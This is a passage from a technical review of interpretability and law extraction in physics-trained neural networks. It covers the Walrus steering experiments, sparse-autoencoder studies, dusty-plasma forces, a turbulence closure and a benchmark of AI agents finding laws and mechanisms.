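| Best probe score (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation with accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Most variation explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that beat guessing after replacement | 44% | 44% | 72% |

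The approximations also pass some of the tests, but this may be a side effect of the networks using the matrix exponential. When Kantamneni and colleagues built artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, the approximations scored about as well on the first and third tests as they had in the real networks. They conclude that the transformers probably use the matrix exponential.

The evidence is good, but the list of candidates was short. The motion also obeys an exact rule that the researchers did not test:

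x_next = 2x cos ωΔt − x_previous

and the velocity obeys the same rule. This method needs only cos ωΔt, which is also one of the coefficients in the matrix, so a network that used it would pass some of the tests for the matrix exponential. To separate the two, one could change only the sine coefficients and see whether the predictions change. The bar in the fourth test was also low, since "guessing" meant always predicting the average of the data.

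The results were much weaker with friction. The matrix exponential explained at most 16% of the variation in the activations, and the paper gives no success rate for replacement. The authors are cautious about how general their finding is.

### A helix in nuclear data

A second early case came from nuclear physics. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks on 3,363 atomic nuclei. The inputs were the number of protons Z and the number of neutrons N, and the main output was the binding energy, the energy needed to pull the nucleus apart. Physicists have had a fairly accurate formula for it since 1935:

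E = a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − a₄(N − Z)²/A + pairing term

where A = Z + N. The first term grows with the size of the nucleus, and the second corrects for particles at the surface, which have fewer neighbours. The third accounts for the electrical repulsion between protons and the fourth for an imbalance between protons and neutrons. The pairing term favours even numbers of each.

The network began with a random list of numbers for each value of Z and N, and training adjusted the lists. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Along the first three directions, the lists for successive values of N lay on a helix. Stretching the helix shifted the predicted energies much as the formula's first term would, and changing its radius seemed to affect the imbalance term. In the network's last hidden layer, one component resembled the first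 term of the formula and another the pairing term. A third had a staircase pattern that nuclear shell theory predicts but the formula lacks.

Principal component analysis sometimes produces waves from data that contain none, so a helix alone proves little. Richardson, Trifinopoulos and Williams (2025), in *The DNA of nuclear models*, followed up with a simpler network and explained why the helix forms. The network needs A, which it can get by adding if position along the axis is proportional to Z for protons and to N for neutrons. It also needs (N − Z)², which stays the same if both numbers increase by one. Angles are a convenient way to store such a difference. If Z sits at an angle θZ around a circle and N at θN, then

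cos(θN − θZ) ≈ 1 − ½θ²(N − Z)²

for small angles, so the network can obtain the square from the angle between them. Progress along an axis combined with rotation around it gives a helix, one for protons and one for neutrons. The two helices differ because only protons repel each other electrically. When the researchers trained the network on simulated data that treated protons and neutrons alike, the double helix became symmetric, as this explanation predicts.

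### Steering a model of fluids

Walrus, a foundation model with 1.3 billion parameters from the Polymathic AI collaboration, takes successive snapshots of a physical system and predicts the next one. Its training data cover 19 kinds of system, including ordinary fluids, plasmas and exploding stars. Nobody can list in advance every intermediate quantity such a model might calculate, so researchers began with contrasts that are easy to see.

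Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, looked for a direction in Walrus's activations that corresponds to vortices. They used simulations of shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and may curl up into whirls. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Collect one group of simulations with vortices and another in which the flow stays smooth.
2. Run Walrus on both and record the activations of its last block of layers, just before it converts them into a prediction.
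3. Average the activations within each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference, Δ, is the vortex direction.
4. While Walrus predicts a new flow, add a multiple of Δ to the activations at every step, then rescale them to their original overall size.

Apart from the scaling, the change is

a → a + αΔ

where a is the activations and α is the strength of the steering. A positive α should produce vortices and a negative α should remove them.

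Steering removed vortices and also created them in a smooth flow. The removal is weaker evidence because Walrus predicts changes from one snapshot to the next, so a flow that started smooth would stay smooth if the steering merely suppressed those changes. That would not explain the new vortices. Fear and colleagues also found a direction for diffusion, which blurred or sharpened the boundary between fluids, and one for speed, which made vortices form earlier or later.

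The two groups of shear flows may have differed in more than their vortices. The paper labels the flows by their Reynolds number, which is high when viscosity is low, and their Schmidt number, which is the ratio of viscosity to the rate at which a dye spreads. At a Reynolds number of 10,000, a run with a Schmidt number of 0.5 is in the vortex group and one with a Schmidt number of 1 is in the smooth group. The dye has no effect on the flow in these simulations, so something else, probably the starting conditions, must have determined whether vortices formed. The direction could therefore partly encode features of the starting flow, such as the number or width of the sliding layers.

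### From fluids to a chemical reaction

The most striking results came from adding the vortex direction to other systems. The researchers first averaged Δ over all positions, so the direction carried no information about where a vortex should go. In a simulation of compressible gases, positive steering produced more and larger vortices, especially along shock fronts, where real vortices tend to form. The locations must have come from Walrus, although the steering may only have exaggerated swirling that was already there.

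The vortex direction was then tested on the Gray–Scott model, a chemical system in which two substances react and diffuse. Nothing flows in this system, so it has no velocity or vorticity. The unsteered simulation contained small moving spots called gliders, which turned into spirals when the vortex direction was added.

Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have learned an abstract idea of rotation that applies across different kinds of physics. The experiment is good evidence that the model uses some of the same activations for curling shapes in different systems, but those activations may represent the appearance of a curl rather than rotation. The Gray–Scott model produces spirals for some values of its two rate constants, and Walrus had probably seen them in training. The steering could have changed the model's estimate of those constants or pushed the prediction towards a familiar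 pattern.

The evidence is also mostly visual. The paper shows images of steered flows but doesn't measure whether they obey the equations, and the authors say this question is open. They report that the changes to pressure and velocity often look consistent with the vortices, though some clearly don't. With one version of the direction, negative steering inverted the pressure pattern, whereas removing a vortex should have flattened it. When the starting flow was far from forming a vortex, the steering strength needed to create one completely distorted the other fields.

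Researchers could settle much of this by steering Walrus for a few steps, giving the resulting flow to a numerical solver, and checking whether the vortex keeps turning as a real one would. They could also add random directions of the same size as a control. The paper reports no such control, so it's hard to know how specific the effect is to the chosen direction.

### Splitting activations into features

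Steering needs two groups of examples that differ in a known way. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can look for meaningful quantities without specifying them in advance. The autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that represents a layer's activations using a few active features out of many.

The need for it arises because a network can store more quantities than it has numbers. Suppose that a layer produces two numbers but stores three features, in the directions

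(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

Neither number belongs to a single feature. Activations of (−1, 1.74) could come from the second feature alone, with a strength of 2. But the three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 1, 3 and 1 would give the same activations. If features are rarely active together, the second feature alone is the most plausible explanation.

A sparse autoencoder makes this choice automatically. Its first half, the encoder, calculates the strengths z of all the features from the activations h and sets negative values to zero:

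z = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations from the strengths:

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

(size of h − ĥ)² + λ · (sum of the strengths)

The first part keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. The original network stays unchanged. The researchers then look at when and where each feature is active to try to work out what it represents.

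Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Walrus. They expanded the layer's 2,816 activations at each location into 22,528 features and kept only the 32 strongest at a time, instead of using a penalty. They then ran Walrus on shear flows.

The 22,528 features were too many to examine by eye, so they were ranked by how well they tracked enstrophy, the square of the vorticity ω added up over the whole fluid. In the reference simulation, the best feature's total activation had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy over time. Shuffling the enstrophy values 100 times to estimate what chance would produce gave a significance threshold of 0.30. About 10% of the features passed this threshold according to the paper's text, or 6% according to a figure caption. Even 6% is more than 1,300 features, so passing is weak evidence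 of what a feature does.

The physics suggests why so many passed. In a two-dimensional flow that nothing stirs, such as this one, the equations of motion give

d(enstrophy)/dt = −2ν × (sum of |∇ω|² over the fluid)

where ν is the viscosity and ∇ω measures how sharply the vorticity varies from place to place. The right-hand side is never positive, so enstrophy can only fall. Any feature whose activation declines steadily will have a high rank correlation with it, whether or not it has anything to do with vortices. Shuffling doesn't guard against this because it destroys the steady trend. When the researchers used the rate of change of enstrophy instead, the best correlation was only 0.50, barely above a threshold of 0.48.

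Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also mapped where the features were active. At an early time step, the top ten features were active in similar regions of two different simulations, such as the channels between sliding layers. At later steps, the resemblance mostly disappeared, and whirls that looked alike did not reliably activate the same features. They acknowledge that this may be due to their method, which examined only one layer with one autoencoder.

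The autoencoder study's results are compatible with the steering experiments, but they make it harder to argue that Walrus stores vorticity as one clearly defined quantity. Fear's group worked at the end of the network and averaged over many simulations, which could reveal a general tendency towards vortices even if no single feature in the middle has a stable role.

### Removing one feature at a time

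In the preprint *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) tried to go beyond correlation by removing features and measuring how the output changed. For six problems, they trained small physics-informed networks, the kind from which Tan and colleagues extracted solutions to known equations. Each network takes a position and a time and returns one value of the solution, such as the temperature of a rod at that point. They split the 128 activations of each network's last hidden layer into 512 features.

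If feature k has strength z and direction d, removing it changes the activations from h to h − zd. The output u is a weighted sum of those activations, with weights w, so it changes by exactly

Δu = z (w · d)

Because w · d is the same everywhere, a map of the output change always has the same shape as a map of the feature's strength. In one network, a feature followed a moving wave, and removing it changed the output along the wave's path. The formula guarantees this match for any feature with a nonzero w · d, though the paper presents it as causal evidence. The experiment does show how strongly each feature affects the output. Removing a feature from an earlier layer would be more informative, because later layers might not respond to the change or might compensate for it.

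The controls don't support the paper's main claim either. Patil and colleagues expected that removing a feature associated with a physical quantity would have a more concentrated effect than removing a random feature of similar average strength. By their definition, the random features had the more concentrated effect in four of the six problems, but the paper reports those four as successes.

Their highest correlation, 0.951, was between x − 30t and a feature in a network that had failed to solve its equation, with an error of 95%. The equation describes a wave moving at speed 30, so its solution depends only on x − 30t. They suggest that the network had learned this key quantity despite its poor predictions, but the feature more likely followed time alone, which is one of the network's inputs. If x runs from −1 to 1 and t from 0 to 1, almost all the variation in x − 30t comes from t, and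 the two have a correlation of −0.998, so a feature that followed only time could have scored just as well.

The features also depended on the autoencoder. When the researchers trained a second one on the same network from a different random start and paired up the most similar features, the average cosine between their directions was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical directions. Random directions paired in the same way would give about 0.25. Only 1.5% of the pairs scored above 0.7. To build a law from such features, a researcher would first have to find some that reappear each time an autoencoder is trained.

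### From a feature to a law

A feature is at most one of the quantities in a law. A law also specifies how that quantity depends on others or changes over time. For example, finding a feature that tracks enstrophy does not by itself give the equation for how enstrophy decays.

Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, ran into this difference when they tried to correct a model of flow past a cylinder. The cylinder sheds vortices at regular intervals, and the model's predictions can keep the right pattern but gradually fall out of step with the real flow. Adding constants to the features or rescaling them had no effect at best and ruined the prediction at worst. What worked was to find pairs of features that oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart, like the position and velocity of a mass on a spring, and rotate each pair (a, b) through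 an angle φ:

a_new = a cos φ − b sin φ

b_new = a sin φ + b cos φ

This moves the oscillation forwards or backwards in time without changing its size. Hu and colleagues fitted the angle, which varied smoothly over time, to a target made by shifting the model's own prediction by a number of frames. The error fell by 26.1% with features from a sparse autoencoder, compared with 16.0% for principal components and 4.1% for the raw activations. The autoencoder produced useful quantities, but the rule that connects them came from what the researchers already knew about the physics of oscillations.

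The nuclear networks show how a researcher can derive a new rule from a network's internal structure. Kitouni and colleagues first ran symbolic regression on the features of the last hidden layer. The resulting formula predicted binding energies better than both the standard formula and one fitted directly to the data, but it was harder to interpret.

Richardson and colleagues looked at the components themselves. The largest ones varied smoothly and matched terms of known formulas. Most of the smaller ones had a simple structure, in which each value was approximately the sum of a number that depended only on Z and another that depended only on N:

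correction ≈ F(Z) + G(N)

This is a statement about nuclei, so anyone can test it without the network. If it holds, the correction for a nucleus follows from three of its neighbours:

c(Z, N) = c(Z + 1, N) + c(Z, N + 1) − c(Z + 1, N + 1)

It also implies that neighbours with the same Z or the same N should be the most useful for predicting a nucleus, because diagonal neighbours share neither number with it. When the researchers checked this against measured masses, the diagonal neighbours did not help. They also found that a 1969 paper had described the same pattern, which physicists seem to have forgotten.

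| Method | Typical error (MeV) |
|---|---|
| Standard formula | about 3.0 |
| Improved formula with F(Z) + G(N), plus special terms for the most stable nuclei | 0.37 |
| Best conventional physics model | 0.28 |
| Neural network (the earlier version, trained on several properties) | 0.13 |
| Best conventional model corrected from neighbours | below 0.12 |

The corrected physics model is at least as accurate as the network, and people can see where its corrections come from. It still needs measurements of neighbouring nuclei, which are scarce for the very unstable nuclei that physicists most want to predict. F and G are tables with up to 274 fitted numbers between them, so the rule is less compact than Newton's law.

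The discovery depended on the small number of inputs. Each nucleus is described by only two, so the researchers could plot each component over all known nuclei and see its structure. For a shear flow, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald gave Walrus six snapshots of four quantities on a 256 by 512 grid, or about three million numbers, and no single plot can show how a feature depends on all of them.

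## Have extracted laws told physicists anything new?

Richardson's group found a useful pattern in nuclear masses, but a paper had already described it in 1969. Most laws extracted from networks are far older, and the researchers knew them before they began. When Lemos's group recovered Newton's law of gravitation from solar system data, they could see at once that the method had worked. But knowing the answer in advance also weakens the evidence, because researchers can choose settings that favour that answer, even without meaning to.

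### How the answer can shape the search

*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* describes its settings in enough detail to show how much they matter. The researchers gave the search program the coordinates of each pair of bodies, but they also calculated the displacements and the distance r in advance to help it. With these, one component of the inverse-square force is m₂Δy/r³, a tree of seven nodes. From the coordinates alone, the same expression would be

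m₂(y₂ − y₁) / [(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)²]^1.5

which has 19. With ten symbols to choose from at each node, the twelve extra nodes would multiply the number of possible strings by a trillion.

The researchers also chose the operations: arithmetic, powers, exponentials, logarithms, comparisons and an IF that switches between two formulas. The force that switched on at a distance of 2 is awkward to write without an IF. The list had no sines or cosines, and none of the laws needed them.

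Someone also has to decide which formula to accept. For the inverse-square force in three dimensions, the researchers expected a mixture of Δx, Δy and Δz, but the formula they extracted had no Δz term. A physicist who knows the law will recognise it anyway and count the search as a success, but one who doesn't has no reason to suspect a missing term.

These choices were reasonable, and a physicist might well make the same ones for an unfamiliar force. The paper also reports which kinds of network failed to yield a law. But readers can't tell how many other settings the researchers tried first, or whether they would have kept these settings if the formula had looked wrong.

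A blind test would be fairer. One group could simulate a force it had invented, and another would have to commit to its network, allowed mathematical operations and rule for selecting an equation before seeing the data. Without such a test, the best evidence comes from problems whose answers nobody knew.

### A formula for dark matter

The 2020 paper includes one such problem. Dark matter, which makes up about 85% of all matter, gathers in clumps called halos, whose gravity draws in the ordinary matter that forms stars. The researchers wanted to predict a halo's overdensity from its own properties and those of its neighbours. If ρ is the density of matter around the halo and ρ̄ is the average density, the overdensity is

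δ = (ρ − ρ̄) / ρ̄

so δ = 1 means twice the average density.

They took 215,854 halos from the last step of a cosmological simulation and linked those within about 150 million light years of each other. They then trained a graph network to predict δ, with a penalty on the size of the messages. Only one number in each message turned out to carry information. Symbolic regression on the message and the node function gave

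δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)

eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

where M is a halo's mass, rᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos and the Cs are fitted constants. Each neighbour contributes according to its mass, and the contribution fades with distance.

For comparison, the researchers used a simpler formula designed by hand, δᵢ = C₁ + (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)eᵢ, where eᵢ is the total mass of all other halos within about 60 million light years.

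| Formula | Fitted constants | Average error in δ |
|---|---|---|
| The same value for every halo | 1 | 0.421 |
| Designed by hand | 3 | 0.121 |
| Extracted, without masses | 7 | 0.120 |
| Extracted, with masses | 7 | 0.0882 |

The extracted formula has a 27% smaller error than the hand-designed one. However, the hand-designed formula counts a halo just inside the cutoff in full and ignores one just outside it. A person could easily have made the cutoff gradual, so some of the improvement may have little to do with the search. A fairer comparison would give the hand-designed formula a gradual cutoff too.

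A version of the formula without masses may be more useful, because astronomers can observe the velocities of halos more directly than their masses. The researchers repeated the procedure with only positions and velocities and got a formula with almost the same form, with the relative speed of two halos in place of the neighbour's mass. This makes sense because heavier halos pull matter towards them faster. The new formula fitted as well as the hand-designed one that used masses.

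The researchers also trained a second network without the densest fifth of the halos and extracted a formula of exactly the same form from it. A formula that merely fitted the quirks of one network would probably have changed.

All of this work used one simulation, which moved matter according to known gravity. The formula is therefore a new summary of what gravity does to dark matter, not a new law of gravity. It worked before anyone could fully explain it, and the researchers left the question of why it differs from the hand-designed formula to a later study.

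### One-sided forces in a dusty plasma

For *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025), Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues filmed plastic spheres in a laboratory at Emory University. The spheres, about a hundredth of a millimetre across, floated above an electrode in a thin argon plasma, a gas in which some atoms have split into electrons and positive ions. Each sphere picked up about 10,000 electrons, so the spheres repelled one another.

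The ions stream down past the spheres at more than 2 km/s and gather beneath each one in a positively charged wake. The wake can attract a lower sphere, but the lower sphere still repels the upper one, so the forces between them are not equal and opposite. Newton's third law doesn't hold for the spheres alone, but it does hold when the ions are included, because they carry away the missing momentum.

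A sheet of laser light swept through the spheres 200 times a second, and a camera took about 40 pictures on each sweep, which gave every sphere's position in three dimensions. Yu's group then assumed that each sphere's horizontal acceleration has the form

accelerationᵢ = Σⱼ f(ρᵢⱼ, zᵢ, zⱼ, sᵢ, sⱼ) · directionᵢⱼ + g(xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ, sᵢ) − γ(sᵢ) · velocityᵢ

and trained three neural networks together, one for each of the functions f, g and γ. The function f describes the push or pull of the other spheres, g the electric fields and flowing ions around them, and γ the drag of the gas. Here ρ is the horizontal distance between two spheres, z is a sphere's height, and s is its average height, which serves as a label for its size because heavier spheres float lower.

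In five experiments with 9 to 18 spheres, the sum of the three terms predicted accelerations in withheld parts of the recordings with an R² above 0.99. Two nearly identical spheres at the same height exerted equal and opposite forces on each other. When one was 0.15 mm higher, the force on it was about twice the force on the lower sphere at the shortest distance. When the height difference was 0.30 mm, the lower sphere was attracted to the upper one.

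Physicists had expected one-sided forces, and earlier experiments had measured them. *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same laboratory, credits machine learning with describing how these forces vary with separation. The study also reports that clusters of as few as two spheres repeatedly broke out of their orderly arrangement and moved like a gas. In simulations, one-sided forces produced these sudden bursts of energy, while extra random noise only made the spheres jiggle more.

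### Charge and range

The unexpected findings concerned charge and range. To measure them, Yu's group took the force learned by the network for spheres at the same height and fitted it to the standard formula for charges in a plasma:

F = (q₁q₂ / 4πε₀ρ) · (1/ρ + 1/λ) · e^(−ρ/λ)

where q₁ and q₂ are the charges, ε₀ is a constant of nature and λ is the screening length, which sets how quickly the plasma weakens the force with distance.

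In the simplest theory, a sphere's charge is proportional to its radius, and therefore to the cube root of its mass. The fits gave

q ∝ m^p, with p between 0.30 and 0.80

and p rose with the gas pressure. The largest spheres in the experiments were about four times as heavy as the smallest, so the theory predicts that they should have 1.6 times as much charge. With p = 0.80, they would have about 3.1 times as much. In an earlier conference abstract, Yu, Burton and colleagues, in *Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems*, had announced a scaling law with a single exponent, 0.74. Since the exponent depends on pressure, no single value can be the law.

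Two unusually good checks support this result. The network gives the acceleration that each force causes, which is the force divided by the mass of the sphere it acts on. When two spheres are at equal heights, the forces between them are equal and opposite, so the ratio of their accelerations gives the ratio of their masses, which was 2.6 for one pair. The drag on each sphere gives a separate estimate of its mass, through its diameter, and the two sets of masses agreed. The researchers also simulated spheres whose charges did follow the cube root of mass. The method recovered those charges correctly, so it is unlikely to have created the discrepancy itself.

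Nobody has explained the discrepancy, though. It doesn't fit what seems an obvious cause, the more frequent collisions between ions and gas atoms at higher pressure. Those collisions should reduce the charge on large spheres and push the exponent below 1/3, but most of the change was upward.

The result for range is weaker. Physicists usually assume that λ depends only on the plasma, but in one experiment it varied by almost a factor of three between pairs of small spheres and pairs of large ones. The standard formula has no term for the wakes, whose positive charge partly cancels the spheres' negative charge at a distance, so fitting it gives a λ that is too short. In the simulated test, wakes reduced the fitted λ by 35%. If larger spheres have different wakes, λ may only appear to depend on size. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and cite a 2010 experiment that had already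 reported that λ increases with size.

The study didn't produce a new formula for the one-sided force. Yu's group used ordinary regression to fit the constants in an existing formula, and the network's force differed systematically from that formula even at equal heights. The trained network is still the most complete description of the force.

### A turbulence equation from a direct search

In *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure*, Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh (2025) found the Chicago turbulence equation by searching simulation data directly, not by extracting it from a trained network. *Physical Review Letters* published the result in February 2026.

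Climate models need such an equation because they divide the air and oceans into cells and calculate only the average flow in each. Smaller eddies still affect that average. For a velocity u, the missing quantity is

τ = (average of u²) − (average of u)²

Suppose half of the fluid in a cell moves at 1 m/s and the other half at 3 m/s. The average is 2 and its square is 4, but the average of the squares is 5. The model can calculate only the 4 directly, so it needs a formula to estimate the missing 1 from the averaged flow.

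The researchers simulated four kinds of two-dimensional turbulence in fine detail and averaged the results over larger cells to get the correct τ. They listed 930 candidate terms built from the averaged velocities and their rates of change, fitted τ as a weighted sum of these terms, and repeatedly dropped terms whose weights were too uncertain. They used only 100 snapshots for each fit.

Earlier searches of this kind had found

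τᵢⱼ = (Δ²/12) Σₖ (∂uᵢ/∂xₖ)(∂uⱼ/∂xₖ)

where Δ is the width over which the flow is averaged and i, j and k stand for directions. Physicists already knew this formula. It follows from assuming that the velocity changes steadily across the averaging width: if the slope is b, the average of the squares exceeds the square of the average by b²Δ²/12. The formula matched the pattern of τ very well, with a correlation above 0.9, but simulations that used it became unstable.

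The reason is that it transfers no energy between large and small eddies. Consider a flow that stretches at a rate s in the x direction and shrinks at the same rate in the y direction. The formula gives τ = Δ²s²/12 in both directions, so the rate at which large eddies lose energy is

−(Δ²s²/12) · s − (Δ²s²/12) · (−s) = 0

The same cancellation occurs in any incompressible two-dimensional flow. In real turbulence, energy passes from large eddies to small ones and back.

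Jakhar and colleagues therefore changed the rule for choosing a formula. The usual rule was to add terms until the correlation with τ stopped improving much, and by that rule the search ended at the old formula. The new rule also required the formula to reproduce the transfer of energy in both directions. Using the same 930 candidates, the search now added

(Δ⁴/288) Σₖₗ (∂²uᵢ/∂xₖ∂xₗ)(∂²uⱼ/∂xₖ∂xₗ)

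which accounts for the curvature of the velocity as well as its slope.

With the extra term, the correlation with τ rose to about 0.99, and the formula reproduced about 62% of the energy transfer instead of none. Simulations stayed stable if the grid was fine enough to capture 80% of the enstrophy. They also reproduced how often extreme vortices occur. Standard formulas do this badly because they drain too much energy from the flow.

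The researchers then found that the new term was the next one in a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function using its slope, curvature and so on. They acknowledge that someone could have derived it by hand decades ago, but nobody had, partly because people didn't understand why the shorter formula failed and preferred other, stable formulas. In the University of Chicago's *Scientists pair AI and human knowledge to tackle notoriously difficult physics question*, Hassanzadeh says the search "gave us confidence that pages and pages of calculations are worth trying".

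The derivation is a stronger check than any fit to data, because the coefficients follow from mathematics and depend only on Δ. It also shows that the equation mainly describes averaging. The same expansion can be used for other smoothly varying quantities, in fluids or elsewhere.

*Learning Turbulence Closures with Physics-Informed Neural Networks for the Rayleigh-Taylor Transition* (2026) extracted a turbulence formula from trained networks, but with more intervention by the researchers than in the Chicago group's work. The study concerns the mixing that begins when a heavy fluid lies on top of a lighter one. The researchers used PySR to find a formula for one coefficient in a model of this mixing. The networks' outputs alone didn't give stable behaviour at late times, so the researchers added 4,000 artificial points at which they set the coefficient to 1.374. They therefore imposed the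 formula's behaviour near those points, whereas the Chicago group changed only the test that a formula had to pass.

### How much the researchers already knew

In the dark-matter, dusty-plasma and Chicago studies, the researchers knew the outline of the answer and used data to fill in a missing part.

| Result | Method | Fixed in advance | Left to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark matter | Trained graph network, then symbolic regression | Neighbours' contributions add up | How a contribution depends on mass and distance |
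| Dusty plasma | Three trained networks, then a fit to a known formula | Newton's second law, forces between pairs, drag proportional to velocity | How forces depend on distance, height and size |
| Turbulence | Equation search on simulation data, with no trained network | 930 possible terms and an energy requirement | Which terms to keep, and their weights |

According to Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025), the physicists met weekly for more than a year to decide how to structure their networks. In the structure they chose, the force between two spheres depended on only five numbers, however many spheres were in the chamber.

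Good data mattered just as much. The dark-matter and turbulence researchers had simulations, which contain no measurement errors. Yu's group had to obtain accelerations from slightly inaccurate positions, and calculating a rate of change twice magnifies the errors. They avoided this by multiplying the acceleration by a smooth function w that falls to zero, along with its slope, at both ends of a short time window. Integration by parts then gives

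∫ x″ w dt = ∫ x w″ dt

so they only had to differentiate w, which they knew exactly. They also needed at least nine or so spheres, because smaller groups tended to settle into rotating crystals in which the distances hardly changed. A network can't learn how a force varies with distance if the distance stays the same.

Existing theory also allowed physicists to recognise what was new. An exponent of 0.80 is surprising only because physicists expected 1/3, and the Chicago group looked for a missing term because they knew the old formula transferred no energy. Without any theory of a system, researchers could still extract a formula but would find it much harder to tell an important discovery from an error in the fit.

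These studies are good evidence that machine learning can measure an unknown part of a partly known equation, but much weaker evidence that it can find the equation when nobody knows which quantities matter or how they combine. The dusty-plasma study by Yu's group comes closest, since it found a real discrepancy with a widely used theory, but its success depended on not assuming Newton's third law. Lemos's group built that law into their network, which was correct for planets. If Yu's group had done the same, their network could not have represented one-sided forces, and they would probably have seen a poor fit without knowing which assumption had caused it.

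## What turns an extracted formula into a principle people can learn?

The Chicago group understood why its turbulence equation had the form it did, while the researchers who extracted the dark-matter formula left that question to a later study. Both formulas were useful, but turning a formula into a principle takes concepts and reasoning that symbolic regression doesn't provide.

### Seeing what follows without calculating

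Philosophers have disagreed about whether they should study understanding. Carl Hempel, who did much to clarify what a scientific explanation is, thought understanding was a subjective by-product of science. Others tied understanding to a particular technique. Lord Kelvin judged whether he understood a subject by whether he could make a mechanical model of it, and Erwin Schrödinger by whether he could visualise it.

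Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a criterion that doesn't depend on the technique. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation, and people can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it. Models and pictures help some people do this. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, adopted this criterion because experimenters can test it just by asking people what follows from the theory.

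Someone who understands Newton's law of gravitation can tell immediately that doubling the distance quarters the force. Working out how long a planet four times as far from the Sun takes to go around it needs one more step. Rearranging the formula for the acceleration on a circular orbit, a = 4π²r/T², gives

T = 2π √(r/a)

When the distance r is 4 times as large, a is 16 times smaller, so r/a is 64 times as large and the orbit takes 8 times as long. The same reasoning works for forces that don't occur in the solar system.

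| How the pull varies with distance | Pull at four times the distance | Period at four times the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1/r² (gravity) | 1/16 | 8 times as long |
| 1/r | 1/4 | 4 times as long |
| Constant | the same | twice as long |
| r (an ideal spring) | 4 times as strong | the same |

Someone who has only memorised Kepler's third law would answer "8 times as long" in every row.

By this criterion, some extracted formulas are much easier to understand than others. A physicist can recognise an inverse-square force in −142m₂Δy/r³, but hardly anyone could predict the behaviour of the equations that Tan's group extracted from the disguised Lorenz system. In Lorenz's own variables, the first equation is x′ = 10(y − x), which means x always moves towards y, and moves faster the further apart they are. So a good choice of variables can make a law easier to understand as well as shorter.

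A false theory can meet the criterion. An astronomer can know the consequences of an Earth-centred model very well, and Krenn and colleagues note that some philosophers think false theories can provide genuine understanding.

### Understanding gained with AI

Krenn and colleagues surveyed dozens of scientists and distinguished three ways a computer might contribute to understanding. It might reveal things nobody can measure, surprise people into having new ideas, or understand something itself. They found examples of the first two but none of the third.

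Simulations of ammonia at high pressure show how a surprising result can become a principle. Researchers expected densely packed NH₃ molecules, but found a stable crystal with alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. They realised that hydrogen nuclei had moved from some molecules to others, a familiar process in acid-base chemistry. Scientists now apply this idea to matter at high pressure without running a simulation. If a computer discovered an excellent battery material but chemists couldn't use the reason for its success anywhere else, the discovery would not have produced understanding in this sense.

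Krenn and colleagues propose two conditions, either of which would show that an AI system understands something. The first is that it can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without exact computation and use them in a new context. The second is that it can transfer its understanding to a human expert. They also propose a test in which a teacher, human or artificial, explains a theory to a student, and a referee then questions both separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations across various contexts, the teacher understands the theory.

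The second condition is more relevant to extracted laws because it requires a person to have learned something. But the test compares explanations, and a student with a good memory can repeat a fluent explanation without being able to use it. The referee would get better evidence by asking the student to predict what happens in a situation the teacher never mentioned.

### Finding the law but not the mechanism

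Newton's theory explained Kepler's rules, and a learner who knows why a law holds can often work out when it will fail. In *MechBench* (2026), Zihan Yu and four colleagues at Tsinghua University tested whether AI agents that can find a law can also find the mechanism that produces it. The agents are language models that analyse data and run code over many steps.

According to 机器之心's *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, the Tsinghua researchers built 512 problems from 16 families of real mechanisms in physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. They altered the mechanisms so that an agent could not answer by reciting a textbook, and they set aside another 80 problems for closer study. For each problem, an agent receives observations and some scientific background, and must give both the law and the hidden mechanism. The researchers check the mechanism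 by using it to calculate an internal quantity that the law alone should not determine. They discard problems for which several reasonable mechanisms would produce the same observations.

These are the results on the 80 problems:

| Model | Found the law | Found the mechanism | Missed the mechanism after finding the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.00% | 13.75% | 64.29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.50% | 47.50% | 43.10% |

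GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, found 28 laws and 11 mechanisms. When the researchers gave it the correct law, it found 45.00% of the mechanisms. Many of its failures therefore began with a missing law, but even with the law it failed on more than half of the problems. 机器之心 stresses that GPT-6 Astra still finds fewer mechanisms than laws. Progress is rapid, though, since the newer model found more than three times as many mechanisms as GPT-5.6 Sol.

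The article's example of an internal quantity, a planet's acceleration towards the Sun, is a poor choice because anyone who knows the size and period of a circular orbit can calculate it from 4π²r/T² without knowing anything about gravity. Jupiter's pull on Saturn would be a better test, because it can't be calculated from Kepler's rules. If many of the benchmark's checks resembled the acceleration example, an agent could pass them without knowing the mechanism.

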